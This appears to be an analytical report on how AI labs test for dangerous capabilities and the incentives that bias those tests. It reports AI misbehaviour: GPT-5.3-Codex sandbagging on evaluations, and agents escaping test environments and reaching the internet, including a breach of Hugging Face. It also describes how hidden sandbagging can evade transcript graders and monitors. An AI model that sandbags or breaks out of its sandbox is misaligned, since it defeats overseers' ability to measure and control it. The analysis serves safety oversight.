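Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. The sample covered two partly trained versions, the finished model and a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to comply with requests. Anthropic's reasoning, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), is that a model might not always state its intention to underperform, but is unlikely to underperform repeatedly without ever stating it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will hold for more capable models, and expects it to fail just when the danger is greatest.

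If a grader that catches every case of sandbagging finds none in 1,000 transcripts, the rate of sandbagging is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the grader catches only one case in ten, the limit rises to 3%. These limits apply to the average rate across every test and all four versions of the model, so the rate on any one test could be higher. Suppose the model sandbags only on the test that decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and does so in all ten of the transcripts from that test. A grader with an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each case would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the model never writes down what it is doing, that chance could be close to zero, and a larger sample would not help.

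hugobowne reports that Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview, using 403 transcripts from the final model and 597 from a helpful-only version. Even with a perfect grader, finding no cases in the 403 transcripts would only put an upper limit of about 0.7% on how often the behaviour occurs in the final model.

In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on the task restored the hidden abilities. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes about its intentions, but testers need correct answers to train the model on.

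Anthropic also suppressed internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and ran several kinds of test, including one of biological knowledge. If a model scores much higher with these signals suppressed, the tester has good reason to suspect sandbagging. An unchanged score is weaker evidence against sandbagging, because the suppression may have been incomplete or may have harmed the model's performance.

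Anthropic's main proposed alternative to realistic tests is to monitor models after deployment. Monitoring can reveal a capability that a model hid during testing but used once deployed, though by then it is too late to add any safeguard that was required before deployment.

The benefit of combining these checks depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If there is a 5% chance that a model is hiding a capability, two independent checks that each catch 60% of cases lower that chance to 0.8% when neither finds anything. If both checks miss the same cases, the chance falls only to 2.1%, the same as with one check. Reviewing transcripts and monitoring a model's reasoning both rely heavily on what the model writes down, so a developer that already does one may learn more from training the model on the task than from adding the other.

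## What happens when tests can no longer rule a capability out?

A rule-out is a judgement, supported by tests, that a model lacks a given capability. Until 2025, rule-outs were the main argument for releasing new models. Lawrence Chan of METR explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that labs implicitly relied on low benchmark scores, because a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. This argument no longer works once models do well on such tests.

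### Why a failed test shows more than a passed one

The blog Planned Obsolescence imagines a lab that wants to know whether its AI could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The lab starts by asking the AI factual questions. AISI asked models questions that a simple web search could not answer, and the best models did as well as biology PhD students who spent an hour on each one. But knowing facts is different from getting a laboratory procedure to work, so FutureHouse, an AI-for-science start-up, described procedures that had gone wrong and asked models what to change. The models did far worse than a PhD researcher would.

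A lab could reasonably release its model based on that second result. If the model had passed, the lab would have learned much less, because a layperson might not know what to ask or might lack the manual skill to act on the answer. The same holds for each harder test, where failing suggests a model is probably safe but passing doesn't establish that it is dangerous.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a lab thinks its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time. What the lab learns from the test then depends on how many harmless models also pass.

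| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 95% | 4.3% | 10% |

A test moves down this table as models improve. In the last row it has reached saturation, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and the lab learns nothing new from a pass.

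Models can saturate a test quickly. Transformer reports that models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in July that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse.

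Labs responded by writing harder tests. Planned Obsolescence warned that this could lead, as soon as 2025 or 2026, to a situation where models match experts on every existing test but decision-makers still find the evidence too thin to justify expensive safeguards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in early 2025 that arguments from inability would fail within a year, and the first one to fail, for biology, did so that May.

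### Three precautionary designations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. Its tests included how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, whether it could get round DNA order screening, and how it handled long virology tasks. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company could not rule out the kind of help that ASL-3 is meant to guard against. Anthropic later described the concern as help for people with a basic scientific or technical education trying to develop weapons.

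The tests did not show that Opus 4 gave such help. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the higher standard of protection. But its policy then required that standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic was also ready to apply the ASL-3 protections. It had ruled out the need for them for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but began preparing them then because it expected the next models to come closer to the threshold, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. Opus 4 launched with classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material, and the company offered rewards for finding ways round them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how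 fast data can leave its systems. A model's weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice a theft. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with a High rating for biological risk. Its scores in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) look unremarkable. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On laboratory procedures it scored highest of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, saw a clearer gain on ten questions that require a thorough literature search. The agent got four right, while the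 older o3 averaged 1.5.

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but it made mistakes that could set back a person with some experience by months. The experts could only estimate how much a novice would gain, because OpenAI did not watch novices attempt the work.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and it wrote that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" but that such steps together could take a model across the threshold. This directly addresses the worry that gradual progress hides a crossing, because the lab compares the new model with the threshold and not only with the last model. OpenAI then applied the safeguards its framework requires at High. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear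 and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave the same rating a month later, in almost the same words.

OpenAI made its first such designation in cybersecurity in February 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex. The previous November, it had placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and predicted in that model's system card that others would cross the threshold soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each with a "canary threshold", a score below which OpenAI would not consider a model High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

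| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| CVE-Bench: finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Flaws in operating systems and other deeper software |
| Simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

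OpenAI calls success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High. It had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough, yet the two models' scores on CVE-Bench, the company's test of consistency, differ by only three percentage points. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The change is larger on the simulated networks, but a model passes a scenario there if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so one with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time. This scoring is sensible for avoiding missed capabilities, but it is a poor way to prove that a model can attack reliably.

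Other evidence suggested a lower rating. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks under realistic constraints. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. The new safeguards included a two-stage monitor, penalties for accounts that repeatedly raise concern, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Critics later disputed whether these measures included every safeguard the framework required.

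The public could easily mistake a "high" rating for proof that a model has the capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), but the company said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks.

OpenAI could still rule out High for AI self-improvement because it had a test on which models could still score higher. Its 20 problems had each delayed a major OpenAI project for at least a day, and GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on them than its predecessor. But Apollo Research found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain doing so. Sandbagging casts doubt on decisions to rule a capability out, but not on the decision to treat the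 model as High in biology, so designating a model as High when in doubt has a practical advantage.

### What happened when novices used the models

The biology designations concerned help for people with little training, and the most direct evidence came from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group had the internet without AI, while the other also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, two of the models that their developers had just designated as a precaution.

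The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
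| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is weak evidence that the models did not help, because the tasks were so hard that the trial could barely have detected help. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, which they had not planned to do. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling, although they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

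The partial results favour the AI group more clearly. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

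The trial could understate what a determined person would gain. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also left out difficulties that a real attacker would face, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project.

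Planned Obsolescence had proposed a more demanding version. Each novice would get $50,000, a space like a garage laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including buying the equipment and getting past suppliers' checks. That would answer more objections, but, as the blog acknowledges, people could still disagree over whether a 5% success rate was alarming. The safety frameworks don't give a number either. OpenAI's High level refers to meaningful help and Anthropic's lower threshold to significant help. If the threshold were a doubling of the chance of success, Hong and colleagues' interval would include values above and below it.

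The results came out nine months after Anthropic designated Opus 4, and by then the models were out of date. A lab that had waited for this evidence before adding safeguards would have gone without them for those nine months and still not have had an answer.

A trial with novices also can't show whether a model has crossed the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, since a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best scientist. But the judgement depends on where help ends and replacement begins, and few people are qualified to decide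 that.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic found automated AI research harder to rule out. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, depended on whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and its *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" them. In one task, which involves making code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness, well past the 300-fold mark that represents about 40 hours of expert work. According to a passage from the card quoted in lifearchitect's *Special edition* (2026), most of the automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4.

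Anthropic ruled it out anyway, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

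METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this overstated the result, because one of the five never answered the question directly. It also notes that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and that the company's survey text described the exercise as an input for ruling ASL-4 "out or in" and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw no sign that the company put strong pressure on anyone, but each of these choices could push answers in the same direction.

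METR's most damaging criticism is that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Suppose that missing a crossing would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. A lab should then add safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so Anthropic could not have learned from even 16 sincere answers whether the chance was above or below 5%. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%.

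It is also doubtful that employees can judge this well. In the passage that lifearchitect quotes, their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. METR's experience with trials of AI and programmers made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately, particularly what a model they have hardly used could do with better elicitation.

Anthropic had reasons for proceeding as it did. Expert opinion already played a large part in its assessments of other risks, and it had no harder benchmark ready. When it released Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard of the higher threshold, for every frontier model more capable than that one, to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. In the resulting report, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The company therefore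 took one precaution that the higher threshold would have required, regardless of the survey's results.

Mowshowitz was unconvinced, writing in his first review of the system card that Anthropic was relying on "vibes" and responding to the use of the survey with "Yikes". He agreed that Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 and considered every other developer's system worse. But he objected in the second part that the process was breaking down and was not on course to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

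METR reached a similar split verdict, accepting that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from use did not yet exist when Anthropic had to decide.

### The longest tasks run out

METR's tests were also approaching a limit. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon was "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate. METR could not give an upper figure because only five of its 228 tasks take a skilled human that long, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

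Five tasks can't separate a good model from a much better one. A model that succeeds on 55% of tasks of that length would pass all five about one time in 20, so a perfect score would only show that a model's true success rate is probably above 55%. Its time horizon could be 20 hours or several weeks. A lower bound of 16 hours is not evidence that the model falls short of a threshold as high as the full automation of research. METR can add longer tasks, but it first has to time people completing them, which takes a month for a month-long task.

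### Measuring acceleration instead

When tests of individual skills can no longer rule a capability out, a lab can look for the consequences of those skills. Under Anthropic's present policy, automation that doubles the rate of progress for a sustained period would also meet the threshold for automated research. This responds to another of METR's criticisms, that a model might carry out all the experiments while people still choose the direction, which would fall short of full automation but could speed up progress enormously.

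Saturation can't hide a doubling in the rate of progress in the same way, but this measure is slow to reveal one. Suppose a lab's index of capability normally rises four points a quarter and each score has a random error of about three points. If progress doubled, the lab would see four extra points after one quarter, which is no more than the typical error in the difference between two scores. After two quarters it would see eight extra points and could be fairly confident. By then it would have made a year's normal progress in six months, and it would still have to work out how much of that was due to AI and how much to more computing power.

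Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives an earlier signal. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026, the month of the staff survey, to 26% in August. A lab that assessed its models every six months could have found almost no AI-led research at one assessment and about a quarter at the next.

The index does not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would take 74% as long and run only 1.35 times as fast. To double the rate that way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The true acceleration could be higher because Claude also helps with research that people lead, or lower if its part of the work was never what held projects up.

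Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Mowshowitz had asked of an earlier case how anyone could trust the results if Claude always evaluates Claude. In that case, Anthropic tested whether its models rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them, and found only a small bias. But Mowshowitz noted that a model might recognise Claude's writing without being told, which would make the test uninformative. For the index, outsiders would need to see human ratings of a sample of the same work. Still, if the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for a modest bias to explain.

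### Caution or discretion?

Precautionary designation is a good answer to much of the argument that labs will miss thresholds. The developers of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex added safeguards without needing to know whether the models had crossed a threshold. The novice trial strengthens the case for this approach because it shows that proof takes a long time and may not settle much.

But the response to Opus 4.6 shows that a failed rule-out does not always lead to a designation. In May 2025, Anthropic's biology tests could no longer exclude the lower threshold, and the company added safeguards. In February 2026, its benchmarks could no longer exclude the next threshold for AI research, and the company used a survey to rule it out instead. It adopted none of the ASL-4 protections except the sabotage report. The survey's conclusion was probably correct, as METR found. Still, once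 its tests were inconclusive, the company could choose what evidence to use in their place.

The burden of the safeguards may explain part of the difference. The ASL-3 protections were ready and blocked only a narrow set of requests, so applying them to a model that did not need them did limited harm. Safeguards at the next level are likely to be more expensive and harder to prepare, so a company will have more reason to question whether they are necessary. If this explanation is right, companies will most reliably treat a model as having crossed a threshold they cannot rule out at the lower levels, where mistakes matter least. OpenAI's later treatment of Astra counts against this, since the company also applied the words "cannot rule out" to its Critical level.

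A written rule can limit a company's discretion. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to having one, because doubt was enough to trigger the next level, but the company still decided how far below a threshold was far enough. The version it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. When tests are saturated, an overall assessment is more honest than a yes-or-no answer, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company should have acted and did not.

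Designating a model as High also removes a reason to keep measuring its capability. From July 2025, OpenAI treated successive models as High in biology without announcing that any had definitely reached that level. Once the safeguards are in place, it makes little practical difference whether a model is just short of High or far beyond it, until it approaches Critical. By then the lab needs to know how far the model has advanced, and it won't learn that from the tests it stopped needing at High.

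## Do labs have reasons not to look, or not to say?

When tests are inconclusive, the person who decides what the remaining evidence means usually works for the company that wants to release the model. That decision can be biased even if nobody lies, because the company may check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, or a worried engineer may assume that another team is dealing with the problem.

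### Writing the rule and judging the result

A developer writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The clearest dispute over this arrangement concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. At that level, the company's framework requires safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, warned that OpenAI might have skipped these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026).

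OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that loses its way after an hour can do less damage unsupervised. The model had also failed all of Irregular's long attack challenges. But OpenAI was cautious about uncertainty only when rating the model. It rated the model High because it could not rule High out, but considered the safeguards unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. A company that can choose which standard to apply to each clause can follow its framework and still reach the answer it prefers, although nothing public shows that this was OpenAI's motive.

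OpenAI has similar discretion at the Critical level. Its policy, as Nolan quotes it, is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI decides when it has specified enough. By 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on the model. Some training and evaluation met the new requirements and could continue, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. A critic could say this was a slowdown, not a halt, and OpenAI could reply that the halt had ended because it had specified the standard.

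Companies don't always assess themselves in their own favour. OpenAI read "many" in its Critical threshold broadly enough to count Astra as past it, though a narrower reading would have spared the company a good deal of trouble.

### What a positive finding costs

Both companies had a lot to lose from delay in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion in August, and it was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at around $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Revenue of $40 billion a year is about $770 million a week. If holding back a better model reduced revenue by 5%, a figure made up for illustration, each week of delay would cost about $38 million.

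Their IPO plans also gave the companies a reason to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. If outsiders later discovered that a model had crossed a threshold, the company could be harmed more than if it had announced the crossing itself. But a missed crossing may never harm the company, while a delay is certain to do so immediately.

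This kind of pressure can distort a finding even if the company runs every test honestly. Suppose a test flags 80% of models that have crossed a threshold and 10% of models that haven't, and repeating it gives an independent result. The company's finding then depends on which results it decides to check again.

| What the company repeats | Crossings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 10% |
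| Positive results, which count only if the repeat is also positive | 64% | 1% |
| Negative results, which it overturns if the repeat is positive | 96% | 19% |

Repeating only the tests that come back positive looks like good scientific practice, and it nearly eliminates false alarms, so staff may think their process has improved. But it also makes a real crossing easier to miss, because the crossing has to show up in two tests instead of one. Anthropic did something similar when it followed up only with the employees whose survey answers implied that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous.

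The computing power that monitoring requires also affects what a company monitors. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference is the running of a trained model). The model that broke out of its test environment in July had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This reason not to look is innocent but circular, because a low estimate of a model's ability leads to less monitoring, which produces less evidence that could correct the estimate.

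### Anthropic's weakened promise to pause

A lab that has promised to pause has much more to lose from a positive finding. In February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause whenever the required safeguards were not ready in time. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

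A serious argument for Anthropic's condition is that if only the more careful companies stop, the less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a similar clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition is most likely to tempt a company to cut corners when its lead is small, which is also when Anthropic's condition does not require a pause.

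The change has opposite effects on the risk of a missed threshold. A company that does not have to stop has less reason to argue that its model falls short of the threshold, so its findings may become more honest. But those findings also have fewer consequences.

Anthropic's later behaviour partly fits the first effect. In August it volunteered that it was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" internally for coding, agentic work and data generation. It also said the model showed "noticeable improvement" on many tasks and that it had no plan to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Five days later, after OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said its own commitment to safe scaling had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

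In November 2026 Axios reported that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that executives would put profits before safety, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly.

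The Axios report is good evidence that the fear exists inside the labs, but much weaker evidence about any particular decision. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* notes that Axios did not name the employees who made the claim about profits or include a response from executives. IBTimes UK also reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time in premarket trading on the day the article appeared, but there is no evidence that the article caused the fall.

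### Less time to test

A lab working to a deadline can miss a dangerous capability without anyone intending to hide it, because slow work is the easiest to drop. That work, such as laboratory studies and attack exercises by experts, can reveal capabilities that quick automated tests miss.

Former employees and other AI professionals told CNBC in 2025 that companies were taking more and more shortcuts in safety testing as they raced to release products. The story, republished by NBC Los Angeles as *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, also reports that OpenAI released a model that April even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

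The April case concerned a model's conduct, not a dangerous capability. More testing time might not have helped, because the testers had already noticed the problem. Apollo's three days with Astra are a better example of a deadline weakening a test. A reader who saw the low rates of misbehaviour without Apollo's caveats would have been reassured. Neither case shows that a deadline caused a lab to miss a threshold.

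### Where do warnings go?

Someone at a lab can notice a warning that the decision-makers never consider. One remedy is a central risk team, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and spread its work across existing teams, with separate people responsible for cyber and biological risk.

OpenAI disputes this. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts agree on most of the arrangement but differ on whether specialists working in different teams still count as one team. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg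 Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

Warnings can get lost whether specialists work beside the people training a model or in a central team. Specialists who work beside those people will hear about odd results sooner, but they may also share their deadlines, and there might be nobody among them who sees that a cyber result and a self-improvement result point the same way. The Next Web argues that central teams, for their part, can end up filing warnings without acting on them. OpenAI had a central team throughout the spring, when some of its staff already knew that agents were getting out of their test environment, so having the team was no guarantee. A month after the team's reported break-up, OpenAI made the strictest capability finding in its history.

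OpenAI has since built systems that depend less on people passing messages along. Its highest-priority alerts now page the safety, security and research teams together. It also has a "Control Room" where staff can monitor the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly, according to Inc. Russia.

Staff may also keep a warning to themselves because they fear the consequences. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

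The details don't settle who is right. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays OpenAI's claim that the researchers' statements left out a further breach of trust. The company has not described that breach.

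The firings could discourage others whatever the true reason for them. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. That is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company. Before the firings, dissent at the labs had been unusually open. Wang had announced that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

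### When a warning becomes routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can come to accept a danger while following its own rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it.

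Engineers had known about the problem since 1981, when they began finding damaged O-rings after some flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. They studied the damage, calculated that the seals still had a safety margin and classed it as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and accepted it too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, because most decisions had gone through the proper reviews.

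The space shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence for the engineers' judgement than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and 24 safe flights in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 12% on each flight.

On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold for the seals to work. Their data were incomplete, and the burden was on them to show that a launch was unsafe. Their own managers eventually overruled them.

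The nearest parallel at an AI lab is a series of apparently harmless escapes from test environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents were reaching the open internet, and after a second alert, on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though only "with the benefit of hindsight".

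Two alerts and one bad decision are consistent with Vaughan's pattern but don't establish it. Her explanation applies only if the staff in June worried less because the escape in May had seemed harmless. They may instead have never heard about the escape, in which case the problem was communication, or they may have misjudged the alert.

The comparison with Challenger is weak in other ways too. The shuttle's design specified how an O-ring should behave, so damage was clearly a deviation, but nobody has specified how often a frontier model should probe the limits of its sandbox. The shuttle also flew with much the same seals each time. Labs keep replacing their models, so a harmless incident with one model is even weaker evidence of how the next will behave.

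Damaged O-rings were a sign that a disaster might happen, but an agent that breaks out of a guarded environment has already shown an ability that a threshold might describe, even if it then does nothing harmful. Staff who judge the incident by the damage it caused may therefore overlook the crossing.

Hindsight also distorts any such account. Vaughan studied a decision that ended in disaster, and investigators looking back at Hugging Face knew which alerts had mattered. We can't tell whether OpenAI's staff dismissed alerts too readily without knowing how many others they dismissed correctly.

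OpenAI has responded to some warning signs before they led to serious harm. Before returning one model to internal use, it added a monitor that can pause a session if the model appears to be bypassing a safety boundary. The user can then review what happened and let the model continue. This works if users examine each alert properly, but if nearly all the alerts are false, users will learn to dismiss them without checking.

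OpenAI's newer rule for its highest-priority alerts is stronger. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced, and a history of harmless incidents would not by itself be enough to keep an agent running.

### What made the companies stop?

OpenAI repeatedly stopped profitable work in 2026, sometimes after outside events and sometimes after its own findings. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that labs are generally reluctant to look for dangerous capabilities.

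| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet | The attack on Hugging Face, which the victim made public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold | The same attack, together with OpenAI's own evidence that Astra might be Critical |
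| September | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet, and other cases of agents exceeding their instructions |
| September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |

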